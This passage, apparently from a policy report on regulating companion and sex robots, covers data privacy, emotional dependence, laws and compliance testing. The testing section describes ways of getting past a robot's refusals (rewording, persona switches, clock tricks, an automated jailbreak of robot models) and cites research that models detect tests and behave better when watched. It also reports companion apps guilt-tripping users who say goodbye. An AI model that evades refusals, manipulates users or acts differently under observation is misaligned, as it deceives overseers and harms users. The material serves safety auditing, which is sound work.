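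A robot's records can also be exposed when it changes hands. The Hookii lawnmower held more than 8.4 gigabytes of logs, maps and camera images, and a used sex robot could hold far more sensitive data. Deleting files often leaves recoverable traces. It is better to encrypt everything on the robot from the first day with a key stored in one chip, then destroy the key at resale, which makes the data unreadable at once. Owners also need a way to erase a robot that no longer starts, such as a removable chip, and so do the heirs of an owner who has died. Dealers that rent out robots should erase them this way after every customer. An accidental reset would erase a companion's whole memory, so the control should require a deliberate act. A reset must also leave the twelve-hour pause after a refusal running, or users could reset the robot to skip the pause.

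### The data rule in testable form

The rule lets an owner choose an outside language model, but the maker must also provide a simpler local one so that nobody has to give up intimate data to use the product. This requirement will raise the price of cheap AI dolls. The time limits are examples.

1. The robot's conversation, touch and sexual functions work with its network connection off.
2. No recording, transcript, memory, or touch or motor log leaves the owner's devices until the owner agrees to that transfer on a separate screen, which names the recipient, the purpose and the deletion date. One action ends the transfer.
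3. The manufacturer receives no count, time or duration of use that it can connect with a device or account. The robot contacts the manufacturer's server on a fixed schedule.
4. One physical switch cuts the power to all cameras and recording microphones, and a light shows when any of them is live. The emergency stop works in either position.
5. The robot discards sound and images within ten seconds of processing them and transcripts within 24 hours. The owner can read, correct and delete every stored memory.
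6. When the robot detects a second person's voice, it saves nothing more until the owner restarts saving.
7. A reset makes all personal data on the robot unreadable within one minute and deletes the manufacturer's copies within 30 days. It also works on a robot that no longer starts.
8. Within 30 days of a credible report that outsiders can reach intimate data, the manufacturer repairs the flaw or shuts down the affected service.

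## Companionship, loneliness and emotional dependence

A robot that remembers its owner is a privacy risk but also better company. An owner may feel understood if a doll asks how his quarrel with his brother turned out, and he may then find it hard to replace the doll or give it up. A user is emotionally dependent on a product when his attachment to it displaces other relationships or he cannot end it without distress. Rules against emotional dependence are hard to write because people buy companion robots hoping to become at least a little attached to them.

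### How a robot builds attachment

A companion robot seems to care about its owner largely because of its memory. The software feeds its notes on the owner back into the language model, so a reply can mention the owner's brother by name. To the owner this looks like a friend's concern, and it becomes more convincing as the notes accumulate.

Constant availability adds to the effect. Friends sleep, work and get tired of a subject, while a U1 will answer whenever it has power. Attachment theory holds that people bond with whoever responds to them reliably. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 people in mainland China and found that those who used companion apps more often were more attached to them. A user one standard deviation above average in frequency of use was typically 0.44 standard deviations above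 average in attachment. The study questioned each person only once, so attachment may lead to more use rather than the reverse.

Emotion detection lets the robot time its responses. Software estimates the owner's mood from his words, his tone of voice or, if there is a camera, his face, and passes the language model a label such as "sad". In response to this label, which is itself intimate data, the robot speaks more softly and may offer a hug.

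A persona's instructions can make the model express affection, for example by greeting the owner with "I missed you." The robot did not miss its owner, because the model produces text only when the software calls on it. Flattery works the same way. 余 illustrates the appeal of AI dolls with a man whose human partner complains that he lasted two minutes, and whose doll tells him that is impressive.

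Touch is something a chatbot cannot offer, and the experiments described earlier suggest that even unwelcome touch can make people like a robot more.

Some companions also plead with users not to leave. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments, these replies led people to write up to 14 times more after saying goodbye, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

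Many of these behaviours look harmless one at a time. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. A kind aunt might say the same things. The concern is the effect of months of such conversations, which a test of single replies would miss.

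### A subscription can charge for the attachment

WMDoll's monthly fee, which 余 calls an "emotional subscription", comes to $1,200 to $2,400 a year, which may be more than the doll cost. The same article reports, without naming a source, that the doll loses its memory of past conversations if its owner stops paying.

If that is right, cancelling becomes harder every month. A man who cancels in the first week loses almost nothing, but after two years he loses a shared history that no competitor can replace. A listener who cancels a music service, by contrast, can find the same songs elsewhere. The company could therefore raise prices for its most attached customers with the least risk of losing them.

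If the company only locks the memories, it can charge the man to get them back. If it deletes them, he can lose the relationship because his bank card expired. There is no good technical reason for either practice. Generating replies costs money, so a monthly fee for conversation is reasonable, but storing old conversations costs almost nothing.

Companies that sell advertising also profit from users' attachment. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a discussion paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that advertising brings the same incentives to AI that degraded social media, and that the risks are harder to detect in AI. Goutbeek finds that the harms and benefits of AI companions depend heavily on how companies design them. A maker that charged only once for the robot would have less reason to prolong conversations, but also less money for repairs and updates.

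### When the company stops

In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. It made Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation. Parents had to explain to young children why their robot friend was going to stop talking. Embodied later released software that let families with the technical skill run a substitute server at home.

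A company can also end a relationship without shutting down. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbot in February 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it.

The largest case so far of users losing their AI companions followed directly from a rule against dependence. On 15 July 2026, the day China's Interim Measures took effect, the AI apps Doubao and Qwen shut down the personas that their users had created. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that users had ten days' notice. Some grieved for personas that spoke like dead relatives or partners, and others for a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved. The Measures did not order the closures, but they largely left companies to decide what counts as sustained emotional interaction,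 and the biggest companies chose the simplest way to comply. As a result, people who were already dependent suffered the abrupt loss that makes dependence harmful.

If the service behind a companion robot ended, its owner would still have the body. Nobody appears to have studied whether a silent figure with a familiar face comforts the owner or makes the loss worse. The question will matter to anyone who receives one of UBTECH's robots customised to resemble a particular person, since the end of the service would amount to a second bereavement.

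### Whether companion robots reduce loneliness

The best-known trials used robots shaped like animals. In 2013 Hayley Robinson and colleagues reported on 40 residents of a retirement home in New Zealand. Half spent two hours a week with PARO, the robot seal, for 12 weeks, while the rest took part in the home's other activities. Loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the others. In 2008 Marian Banks and colleagues reported on 38 nursing-home residents who had visits from a living dog, from Sony's robot dog AIBO or from neither. After eight weeks, residents visited by either dog were less lonely than those who had no visits. A person usually brings the robot in these settings, so some of the benefit may come from the human company.

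Studies of people who live alone, whom companies most want as customers, are not much larger. One lasted two months and had 60 older participants, 30 in each group. By the formula used earlier for doll owners, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.72 standard deviations, which is large for any treatment of loneliness. A pilot of LOVOT, a warm, wheeled Japanese robot that does not talk, had 15 participants and no control group, so any improvement might have come from the researchers' attention or the robot's novelty. Some studies of Hyodol, a talking doll that South Korean local governments give to older people, also had null results, but a small trial can miss a modest benefit.

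*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) covers 32 studies from 2020 to 2026 of technology meant to help people over 60 with loneliness or with returning home from hospital. The evidence was strongest for conversational software, voice assistants and companion robots. Zhang and Qin did not grade the quality of the studies, and they note that much research on digital health measures whether people accept a technology rather than whether they become less lonely.

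Even a clear fall in loneliness could be ambiguous. Zhang and Qin define loneliness as distress at the gap between the relationships a person wants and those they have. A robot can close that gap by providing company or by making the person want less from other people. Either would improve the score on a loneliness questionnaire, but critics of these machines fear the second. Researchers can tell the two effects apart only if they also record how often participants see and call other people.

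None of this evidence concerns sex robots or lifelike humanoids, and the effects of a robot seal in a day room are a poor guide to how a talking doll affects a divorced 43-year-old man.

### Chatbots, which have no body

Researchers have run larger controlled studies of companion chatbots. In experiments published in 2025, De Freitas and other colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion immediately reduced loneliness, about as much as a conversation with a person did and more than watching online videos did. In their 21-day trial, described earlier, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on people's social lives.

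Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025, assigning them different voices and kinds of topic. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. In month-long trials with more than 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. People's enjoyment faded over the weeks while signs of attachment did not, and emotional conversation produced no discernible gain in psychological or social health.

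However, Liu and colleagues found that attached users of companion apps were less lonely, with a coefficient of −0.32, and reported greater wellbeing. Squaring the coefficient suggests that attachment accounts for about a tenth of the differences in loneliness. They sampled only current users, which probably excluded most people whom an app had disappointed. The controlled studies provide much stronger evidence for short-term comfort than for lasting relief.

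It is disputed whether these results carry over to a machine with a body. The Chinese law firm Han Kun argues in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) that a body does not necessarily increase dependence. Its reasoning is that users can imagine a text or voice companion however they like, whereas today's robots are visibly unlike people, which interferes with the fantasy. Han Kun makes an exception for highly realistic robots that take the form of a particular character, as some AI dolls do.

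The laboratory evidence points the other way, but it measures reactions in short encounters, and dependence takes months to develop. Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments in 2015 and found that people were more persuaded by a robot in the room than by one on a screen, and viewed it more favourably. In 2006 Kwan Min Lee and colleagues found that a physical robot seemed more like a social presence than a version on a screen, but one that did not respond to touch made a worse impression. Lonely people responded more positively than others did.

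No published trial appears to have compared people's dependence on the same companion with and without a body. RealDoll plans to have a doll's head and a phone avatar share one memory, which could make such a trial possible. Researchers could randomly assign some owners to receive the head first and others to spend six months with only the avatar.

### What the laws require

Few countries have laws on AI companions. The European Union has none aimed specifically at them, as European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out, though its general laws on AI, online platforms and data may apply. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven American states with such laws.

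| Law | Status | With any user, the robot or its maker must | With minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | State that it is AI; give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use; warn users who show signs of dependence; stop when asked | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; obtain a guardian's consent under 14; provide a minor mode |
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; follow a suicide protocol | Remind them every three hours; limit sexual content |
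| Washington, HB 2225 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Remind users every three hours that it is AI; follow a suicide protocol | Remind them hourly; avoid listed manipulative tactics |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Disclose that it is AI; follow a suicide protocol | Remind them every three hours; avoid listed manipulative tactics |
| EU, AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | In force | State that it is AI unless this is obvious; use no manipulative technique that causes significant harm | Not exploit their age in a way that causes significant harm |
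| EU, KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | No duty specific to adults | Avoid design likely to create emotional dependence; keep no memory between conversations by default |

Only the Chinese Measures treat dependence in adults as a harm in itself. Article 8 forbids companies to cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. A doll that praises everything its owner does could violate this rule. Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing human contact a goal of the service. Article 19 requires that users be able to leave easily, including by voice, and forbids the service to keep them talking after they ask to stop. This prohibits the manipulative responses to goodbyes that De Freitas studied.

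A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, less than the price of one U1 Lite, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also suspend the service, which would cost a large company far more. Companies must assess the safety of their service before launch, but Just Security notes that the assessment categories don't include emotional dependence.

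The California and Oregon laws focus on suicide, self-harm and the protection of minors. According to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, users can sue for damages and legal costs over violations of SB 243. An adult who becomes dependent on a talking doll would have no claim under SB 243 for dependence alone, provided the doll disclosed that it was not human and its maker followed the suicide protocol.

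The EU's AI Act is less strict than it looks, because its ban on manipulation applies only if a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A lonely man who pays $200 a month for a companion robot and sees his friends less would struggle to prove that. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). Article 50 does affect care homes, because a home that uses a robot with software for recognising emotions from faces or voices has to tell residents that the software is in use.

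### Which robots the definitions cover

The Chinese Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They mention text, images, audio and video, but neither include nor exclude devices. A U1 that chats with its owner every evening almost certainly qualifies. But the Measures protect only the public in China, not WMDoll's customers in the United States and Canada.

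Fullerton questions whether the Measures cover sex robots. The Measures' definition includes an AI doll's speech if the doll provides continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 also forbids obscene and pornographic content, so such a doll sold in China could express affection but not talk explicitly about sex, even if it was made for sex.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. According to Perkins Coie, it excludes stand-alone devices that act as a speaker and voice assistant, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to arouse emotion. This exempts a smart speaker that sets timers but not a companion robot. Some other states' laws apply only if the system also asks personal questions without prompting, so a manufacturer could avoid them by programming its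 robot never to do so.

PARO and LOVOT probably fall outside the Chinese and Californian definitions because neither imitates a person or holds a conversation. People can still become deeply attached to them. The exemption is defensible because these robots cannot plead or make promises without speech, but a company could exploit the attachment through a subscription.

The AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they have a robot body. Roeingh notes that the KIDS Act's definitions can cover both dedicated companions and general chatbots, and that its duties depend on whether minors can access the system. UBTECH could argue that the U1 is for adults only, but a regulator could reply that a robot in a family's living room is accessible to everyone who lives there.

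It is often unclear which company has to comply. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese Measures for leaving this unclear and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If a doll maker rents its language model from another company, the maker knows that the customer has been talking for two hours, while the supplier sees only separate requests, so the maker should give the reminder.

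### Whether reminders help

Nearly all these laws depend on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Han Kun expects this to make dependence much less likely. There is little reason to think so for adults who bought the robot themselves, because they already know it is a machine. Liu and colleagues cite research on people who grieved the loss of an AI companion although they knew it was not real.

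A reminder protects people who could mistake the robot for a human, such as a visitor who hears a U1's voice from the next room. It needs more care with a person with dementia who believes the robot is her husband, because being told every two hours that he is a machine might frighten her each time.

Hours of use are also harder to count for a companion robot than for a chat window, because the robot may stand in the kitchen all day and exchange a few words each hour. A maker could count conversation and end a session after a gap of perhaps ten minutes. It could also count physical contact; otherwise a user who lay in a robot's arms all evening without speaking would never reach two hours. China's planned humanoid standard would require the reminder to continue for as long as the robot is on, so the drafters will have to choose a form that owners can tolerate, such as a small light instead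 of a repeated announcement.

### Children and teenagers

Parents cannot be the only safeguard, because many do not know what their children do with AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used it, 14% confided in it.

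Governments disagree about which chatbot roles are dangerous for minors. China forbids virtual partners and relatives for minors. The British government announced in June 2026 that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, but McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that most teenagers use ChatGPT as a confidant, not as a romantic partner. The European proposal would also cover confidants. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer play "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

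A ban on sexual and romantic roles with minors is easy to justify, since no child loses anything of value. According to Perkins Coie's summary, SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures against showing a known minor sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A robot that silently caressed a 15-year-old would do neither. Other criminal and safety laws would apply, but laws on companion robots should also cover touch.

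A rule against robots calling themselves a child's friend is harder to justify, because toys have long done so and Moxie was meant to help children practise social skills. It makes more sense to forbid robots from sulking when a child leaves or presenting themselves as better than the child's other friends. For minors, Washington and Oregon already forbid tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment.

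Proposals differ on whether companions should remember what users tell them. The KIDS Act would stop companions from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Liu and colleagues recommend better continuity and memory for companion apps because they associate attachment with wellbeing, but their single survey is not enough to justify this for children. Roeingh points out that a companion without memory might not know that a child had talked about suicide the night before. The KIDS Act's safety exception would address this, but the system would have to store sensitive conversations.

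Age checks at the shop do little once the robot is in the house, and account checks are easy to evade. ByteDance directed users of its Doubao chatbot to a companion app called Maoxiang. Just Security reports that the app's minor mode leaves only four personas: three teachers and a homework helper. But the app's privacy policy made age verification optional for the company, and children can register with an adult's identity number.

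A robot could estimate a speaker's age from face or voice, but it would have to analyse everyone in the room and would often misjudge people close to 18. It would be simpler to lock the robot, so that it treats every speaker as a possible child until an adult whose age the company has verified enters a code. It would lock again at the end of the session. The lock would mildly annoy owners, and a teenager who learned the code could get past it, but it would protect a visiting grandchild whom an account check would miss.

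### Whether restrictions hurt lonely people

The most serious objection to these rules is that they will harm lonely people. Someone who is housebound, disfigured or very shy may have no realistic chance of the human company that regulators want to protect, and taking away the machine would leave that person without a companion. The closures in China show that this can happen. Just Security adds that smaller apps kept running, so users may have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

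The objection is stronger against rules that remove companionship than against rules that stop robots from pressuring users. Making a lonely person feel guilty for going to bed does not help him. De Freitas's experiments suggest that this prolongs the conversation without making it more enjoyable, so users would lose very little if such appeals were banned. They would also lose very little from a ban on withholding memories until the customer pays. But limits on hours, affection or memory for adults would take away what people want from a companion. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a Virginia legislative study, recommends regulating design features instead of content and letting users set their own preferences.

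A regulator who wanted to restrict only dependent users would need a way to tell dependence from ordinary attachment, and no robot can do this well. Distress at losing the product doesn't prove dependence, since people also grieve for their dogs, and we don't usually think they were wrong to keep them. Long hours of use don't prove it either, since a housebound woman who talks to a robot for six hours a day may be giving up only television.

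Better signs are that the person has tried to cut down and failed, has stopped seeing people they used to see, or keeps going back without enjoying it. Recognizing these signs requires knowing about the person's life before the robot arrived, which a therapist could ask about. A robot would have to infer the signs from intimate data, and it would often be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 owners are dependent, and a detector identifies 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 400 dependent owners and 950 others, so about 70% of its warnings would go to people who are not dependent. A mistaken suggestion to call a friend would do no harm, but locking the robot by mistake would.

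Roeingh gives three examples of the grey area between reliance and attachment: a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. A regulator can test for these behaviours without diagnosing anybody. A rule based on them would not prevent all dependence. Some owners will withdraw from human company because the robot is pleasant, and a free society has to leave most adults to make that choice.

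### The rule in testable form

The rule lets a robot be as affectionate as its adult owner likes, except when affection would put pressure on him. The periods are examples.

1. When a user says goodbye, asks to stop or switches the robot off, it replies with at most one neutral sentence and ends the conversation within five seconds. It does not ask him to stay, express hurt or start another conversation unless he has scheduled one.
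2. The robot never discourages contact with other people, and never claims that it will suffer if the user leaves, cancels or sees someone else.
3. Whatever persona it is using, the robot answers truthfully when someone asks whether it is a person. It identifies itself as a machine to every new speaker and shows a visible sign of this while it is on.
4. The robot never mentions payments, upgrades or subscriptions in conversation. The company sends such messages separately.
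5. If payment stops, the robot keeps its memories and its local conversation. The owner can export the memories at any time, free of charge, in a format that other products can read.
6. Before the first sale, the manufacturer deposits with an independent party the software that the robot needs to work without the company's servers. That party releases it to owners if the company closes or ends the service, and the company gives six months' notice whenever it can.
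7. Until a verified adult unlocks it, the robot engages in no romantic or sexual speech, touch or role-play with anyone, and carries no memory of the conversation into the next one except a warning about someone's safety. It locks again when the session ends.
8. A robot for children never takes the role of a partner or of a member of the child's family.

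## How compliance with the rules could be checked

An inspector can test compliance with the conduct rules proposed in the earlier sections, but only on a few robots, for a few weeks, with one version of their software. An owner may keep a robot for ten years while its software changes, so a test result means little unless the inspector also states what the test could have missed and how long the result holds.

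### A test for each rule

| Rule | Test | What a clean result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Testers request forbidden scenes, then try to get past the refusal | The overrides they tried do not work on this version | Tricks nobody tried |
| Touch | The robot embraces a dummy with pressure sensors, which plays recordings of "no" and "stop" | Force and release time stay within limits in the poses tested | Unusual bodies, poses and voices |
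| Appearance | A panel judges the finished product; testers ask for a child persona and order a copy of someone who has not agreed | The sample is clearly adult, and the software and the sales staff refused | Faces and personas that owners add later |
| Data | The laboratory records all network traffic and copies the storage chips before and after a reset | Nothing unexpected left the robot during the test | Transfers that begin later, and encrypted contents |
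| Dependence | Simulated users talk to the software for simulated months and say goodbye each evening | The software did not plead with them | Effects on real people |

To check the refusal rule, testers would ask the robot to act out a rape, then try to get past its refusal as an owner might, by rewording the request, calling it a rehearsal for a play, switching personas, buying an upgrade, restarting the robot and setting the phone's clock forward twelve hours. Cameras would record whether the robot stopped and moved clear within five seconds. Under Bhardwaj's proposed audit, any override that testers can trigger is a design failure. Auditors also have to read the settings and the code, because conversation alone will not uncover a hidden service command.

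A robot that refused everything would pass this test, so testers should include as many permitted requests as forbidden ones. Some of the speakers should have strong accents or speech impairments.

Because of the twelve-hour pause after a refusal, one robot can complete only two trials a day, and 300 trials would take 150 days. A test mode that skipped the pause would be an override. Ten robots could finish in 15 days. The laboratory could also hold most of the conversations with a copy of the software and use the robots for a final check.

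The touch test needs dummies of several sizes with pressure sensors at the throat, chest, hips and hands. If the Model L has 165 movements, testing each with three sizes of dummy and giving the stop command at three moments would take 1,485 runs, or about 50 hours at two minutes each. Each movement added by a later update would need nine more runs. In some runs, testers should cut the power mid-embrace. Dummies can't show whether a grip feels frightening, so volunteers should try the gentler contacts once the robot has passed these tests.

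Testing compliance with the rule against child personas could expose the testers to prosecution, because they would be trying to produce sexual material about a child. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such material. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, accept evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) of these systems as legitimate where national law provides a defence. Any law on robots would need a similar exemption.

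To check the data rule, the laboratory could leave the robot idle for one week, use it heavily the next, and compare the traffic. If the robot contacts the company on a fixed schedule and sends nothing about use, the traffic should be the same in both weeks. But a maker could hide a count of sexual encounters, which fits into a single byte, in an encrypted message of constant length, so the maker has to give the laboratory the decryption keys. Testers could also tell the robot about an invented illness with a unique name, then request a copy of their personal data from the company, as the GDPR allows. If the copy included the name, the company must have kept data from the conversation. If it didn't, the company might still have the data, because its answer could be incomplete. The laboratory would also reset the robot and search its chips for the name to see whether the reset had erased it.

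A test of whether a robot pressures its user to stay has to be long, because months of conversation can have an effect that no single reply does. One language model could play a lonely widower who talks to the robot's software every evening, mentions a friend's invitation and then says goodnight. A second model could flag any reply that pleads, sulks or criticizes the friend, and people would check a sample of its judgments. This would show whether the software follows the rule, but not whether a real widower would become dependent anyway.

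### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 such trials it could be up to 1%, and after 3,000 up to 0.1%.

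For a robot that must never act out a rape, a 1% failure rate is not very reassuring. If 1,000 owners each made one forbidden request a week, there would be about 520 failures a year. A single owner who made 100 requests would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The pause would slow him down, since 100 requests would take at least 50 days, but it would not stop him.

The test for the word "stop" can be much larger because a laboratory could play 3,000 recordings of different people in different rooms in a day or two. If the robot obeyed every one, the laboratory could estimate that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of such commands.

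A maker can also make the calculation misleading by testing in secret until it gets the result it wants. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A maker that repeated the test 14 times and published only the best run would have about an even chance of reporting no failures. Either an outside laboratory should do the testing, or the maker should register each run before it starts. A failure should also raise the number of trials required. A robot that fails once would need about 475 trials, not 300, to support the same 1% limit.

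### Why the result weakens

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but they often are not. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 wordings, each used ten times, and the robot nearly always treats the same wording the same way. The test then provides only about 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the failure rate could be close to 10%. Likewise, if 100 of the simulated widowers each say goodbye on 60 evenings, the laboratory has 6,000 goodbyes but only 100 histories. If no history ends in pleading, the laboratory can conclude that pleading occurs in at most about 3% of histories, but not that it occurs in at most 0.05% of goodbyes.

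Determined users are a bigger problem because they look for a request that gets past the refusal and share it, as users of the virtual Harmony did on their forum. The percentage of test requests refused gives almost no indication of whether such users will succeed. The laboratory should therefore report a separate result for skilled attackers, such as "two testers spent 40 hours each and found no way past the refusal".

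Makers cannot be expected to build safeguards that withstand every attack. The Digital Omnibus sets a reasonable limit in its recitals on AI that generates abusive images, under which safeguards should take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them that need no significant technical modification. By that standard, a robot's maker would be responsible if a user got past the safeguards with clever wording, but not if the owner replaced the chip.

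A published list of prompts soon loses its value, because a maker can train its software on the list. Laboratories should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. They should also make the test conversations look ordinary, because researchers showed in 2025 that language models can often detect tests, and a model that does so may behave better during a test than in normal use.

The 300 trials also describe only one software version, and the next has passed none. Repeating everything after each security fix would discourage makers from issuing fixes, so the retest should depend on what has changed:

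- After a change to the language model, the persona instructions or the refusal filter, the laboratory repeats the conversation tests in full.
- After a change to the motor software, it repeats the dummy tests for the movements affected, and the stop test for all of them.
- After a change to the app or the network code, it repeats the traffic and storage tests.

*The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes a way to check changes to robots without long delays. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical software get approval in advance for defined categories of change, and Ingold would extend such plans to home robots. Somnia, for example, could get approval for "new positions within the existing force limits" together with the test that each new position must pass.

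For a doll that relies on another company's model, the maker should also run a small automatic check every day. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, a check of 60 trials would have about a 95% chance of detecting the increase on the first day.

### Benchmarks that already exist

Makers and laboratories could adapt some existing tests. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts that people might send to an AI companion, covering 31 kinds of behaviour. Evaluators classify each reply by whether it reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All the models they tried, from four developers, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The method would suit the language model in a doll, but it scores single replies. It also treats warmth as a warning sign. The dependence rule does not, so an inspector would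 have to count replies that plead with the user or discourage other contacts instead. De Freitas's list of manipulative responses to goodbyes fits the rule more closely.

Tests of robots controlled by language models have had worse results. In a 2025 study, Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked several models to judge instructions for a robot, some of them harmful. Every model failed. Many approved of taking away a person's wheelchair or cane, and some considered it acceptable or feasible for a robot to photograph someone in the shower without consent. These acts are similar to those covered by the touch and data rules. The models were general-purpose and lacked a robot maker's own safeguards, so the results show what a maker must add, not how a finished product behaves.

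In late 2024 a team at the University of Pennsylvania used an automated program to rewrite forbidden commands until a robot's language model accepted them. The program worked on all three systems the team attacked, including a robot dog from Unitree. A laboratory could test a sex robot's refusals with the same kind of program, which would try many more wordings than a human tester.

None of these benchmarks tests a sex robot, and no one appears to have published a test of whether such a robot keeps refusing. A laboratory that could get a robot could build such a test from existing parts in a few months.

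### The European route

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out who checks a robot's body. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Robots that companies have already placed on the market under the old directive can stay on sale.

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For most machines, the maker does it alone. It assesses the risks, compiles technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Only some machines need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Whether the U1 would need one depends on several questions:

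1. *Is it machinery?* The definition covers linked parts, at least one of which moves under power. The U1 qualifies. RealDoll's moving heads probably do too, but a plain doll does not.
2. *Does an exclusion apply?* The Regulation leaves out many household appliances, which fall under electrical safety rules instead. The Commission's guide to the old directive took this to mean machines for housekeeping, such as washing machines, so a companion robot probably stays inside.
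3. *Does machine learning perform a safety function?* A neural network that recognises "stop", or notices that someone is pushing the robot away, would seem to do so.
4. *Is that system's behaviour fully or partially "self-evolving"?* If it is, the U1 needs a notified body. If not, UBTECH can certify the robot itself.

The last question has no clear answer. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation never defines the term and may apply it more widely than many engineers would expect. A recogniser that keeps learning from its owner's voice clearly counts, but one trained only in the factory might not. UBTECH would have an obvious reason to prefer the narrow reading, which leaves out the second kind.

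Outside assessment would also cover less than buyers might expect. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), notified bodies assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. The same guidance treats sales literature as outside the technical file, so assessors would not check a promise that conversations stay on the owner's device if it appeared only in an advertisement. Certificates last up to five years, and a robot's software could change substantially in that time, as WMDoll's did when it went from smart-speaker software to ChatGPT in less than four years.

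Some of the mandatory requirements would still help with the touch rule. The Machinery Regulation requires that a stop command take priority over a start command, and that losing power or the network not create a danger. Makers must design the machine so that users can test its safety functions where applicable. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate what it is going to do and why, which is nearly the first step of the permission sequence. But the requirements do not mention consent. They also do not cover acting out rape, copying a person's face or pleading with a user, and rules on these would need a separate law.

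Makers have few detailed standards to follow. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that none of five ISO safety texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published when a French guide reviewed them this year. The Commission has published parts of its guide to the Machinery Regulation, including a chapter on tampering. But according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's guide had not agreed by October on the chapter about AI safety functions, which robot makers need most.

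The Digital Omnibus has also postponed the AI-specific duties. Under it, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

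Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves people without legal protection for two years. Makers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a right that is not in the law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. If a robot held its owner too tightly, the owner would be in the same position. Their criticism is fair for the learning parts of a robot, but the requirements on stopping and mechanical force will still apply from January.

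The Commission could close the largest gap without a new law. It can add categories of machines to the list of those that need outside assessment if they present a serious risk and lack harmonised standards. Robots designed to embrace people or put their weight on them would be good candidates.

### China and the United States

| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
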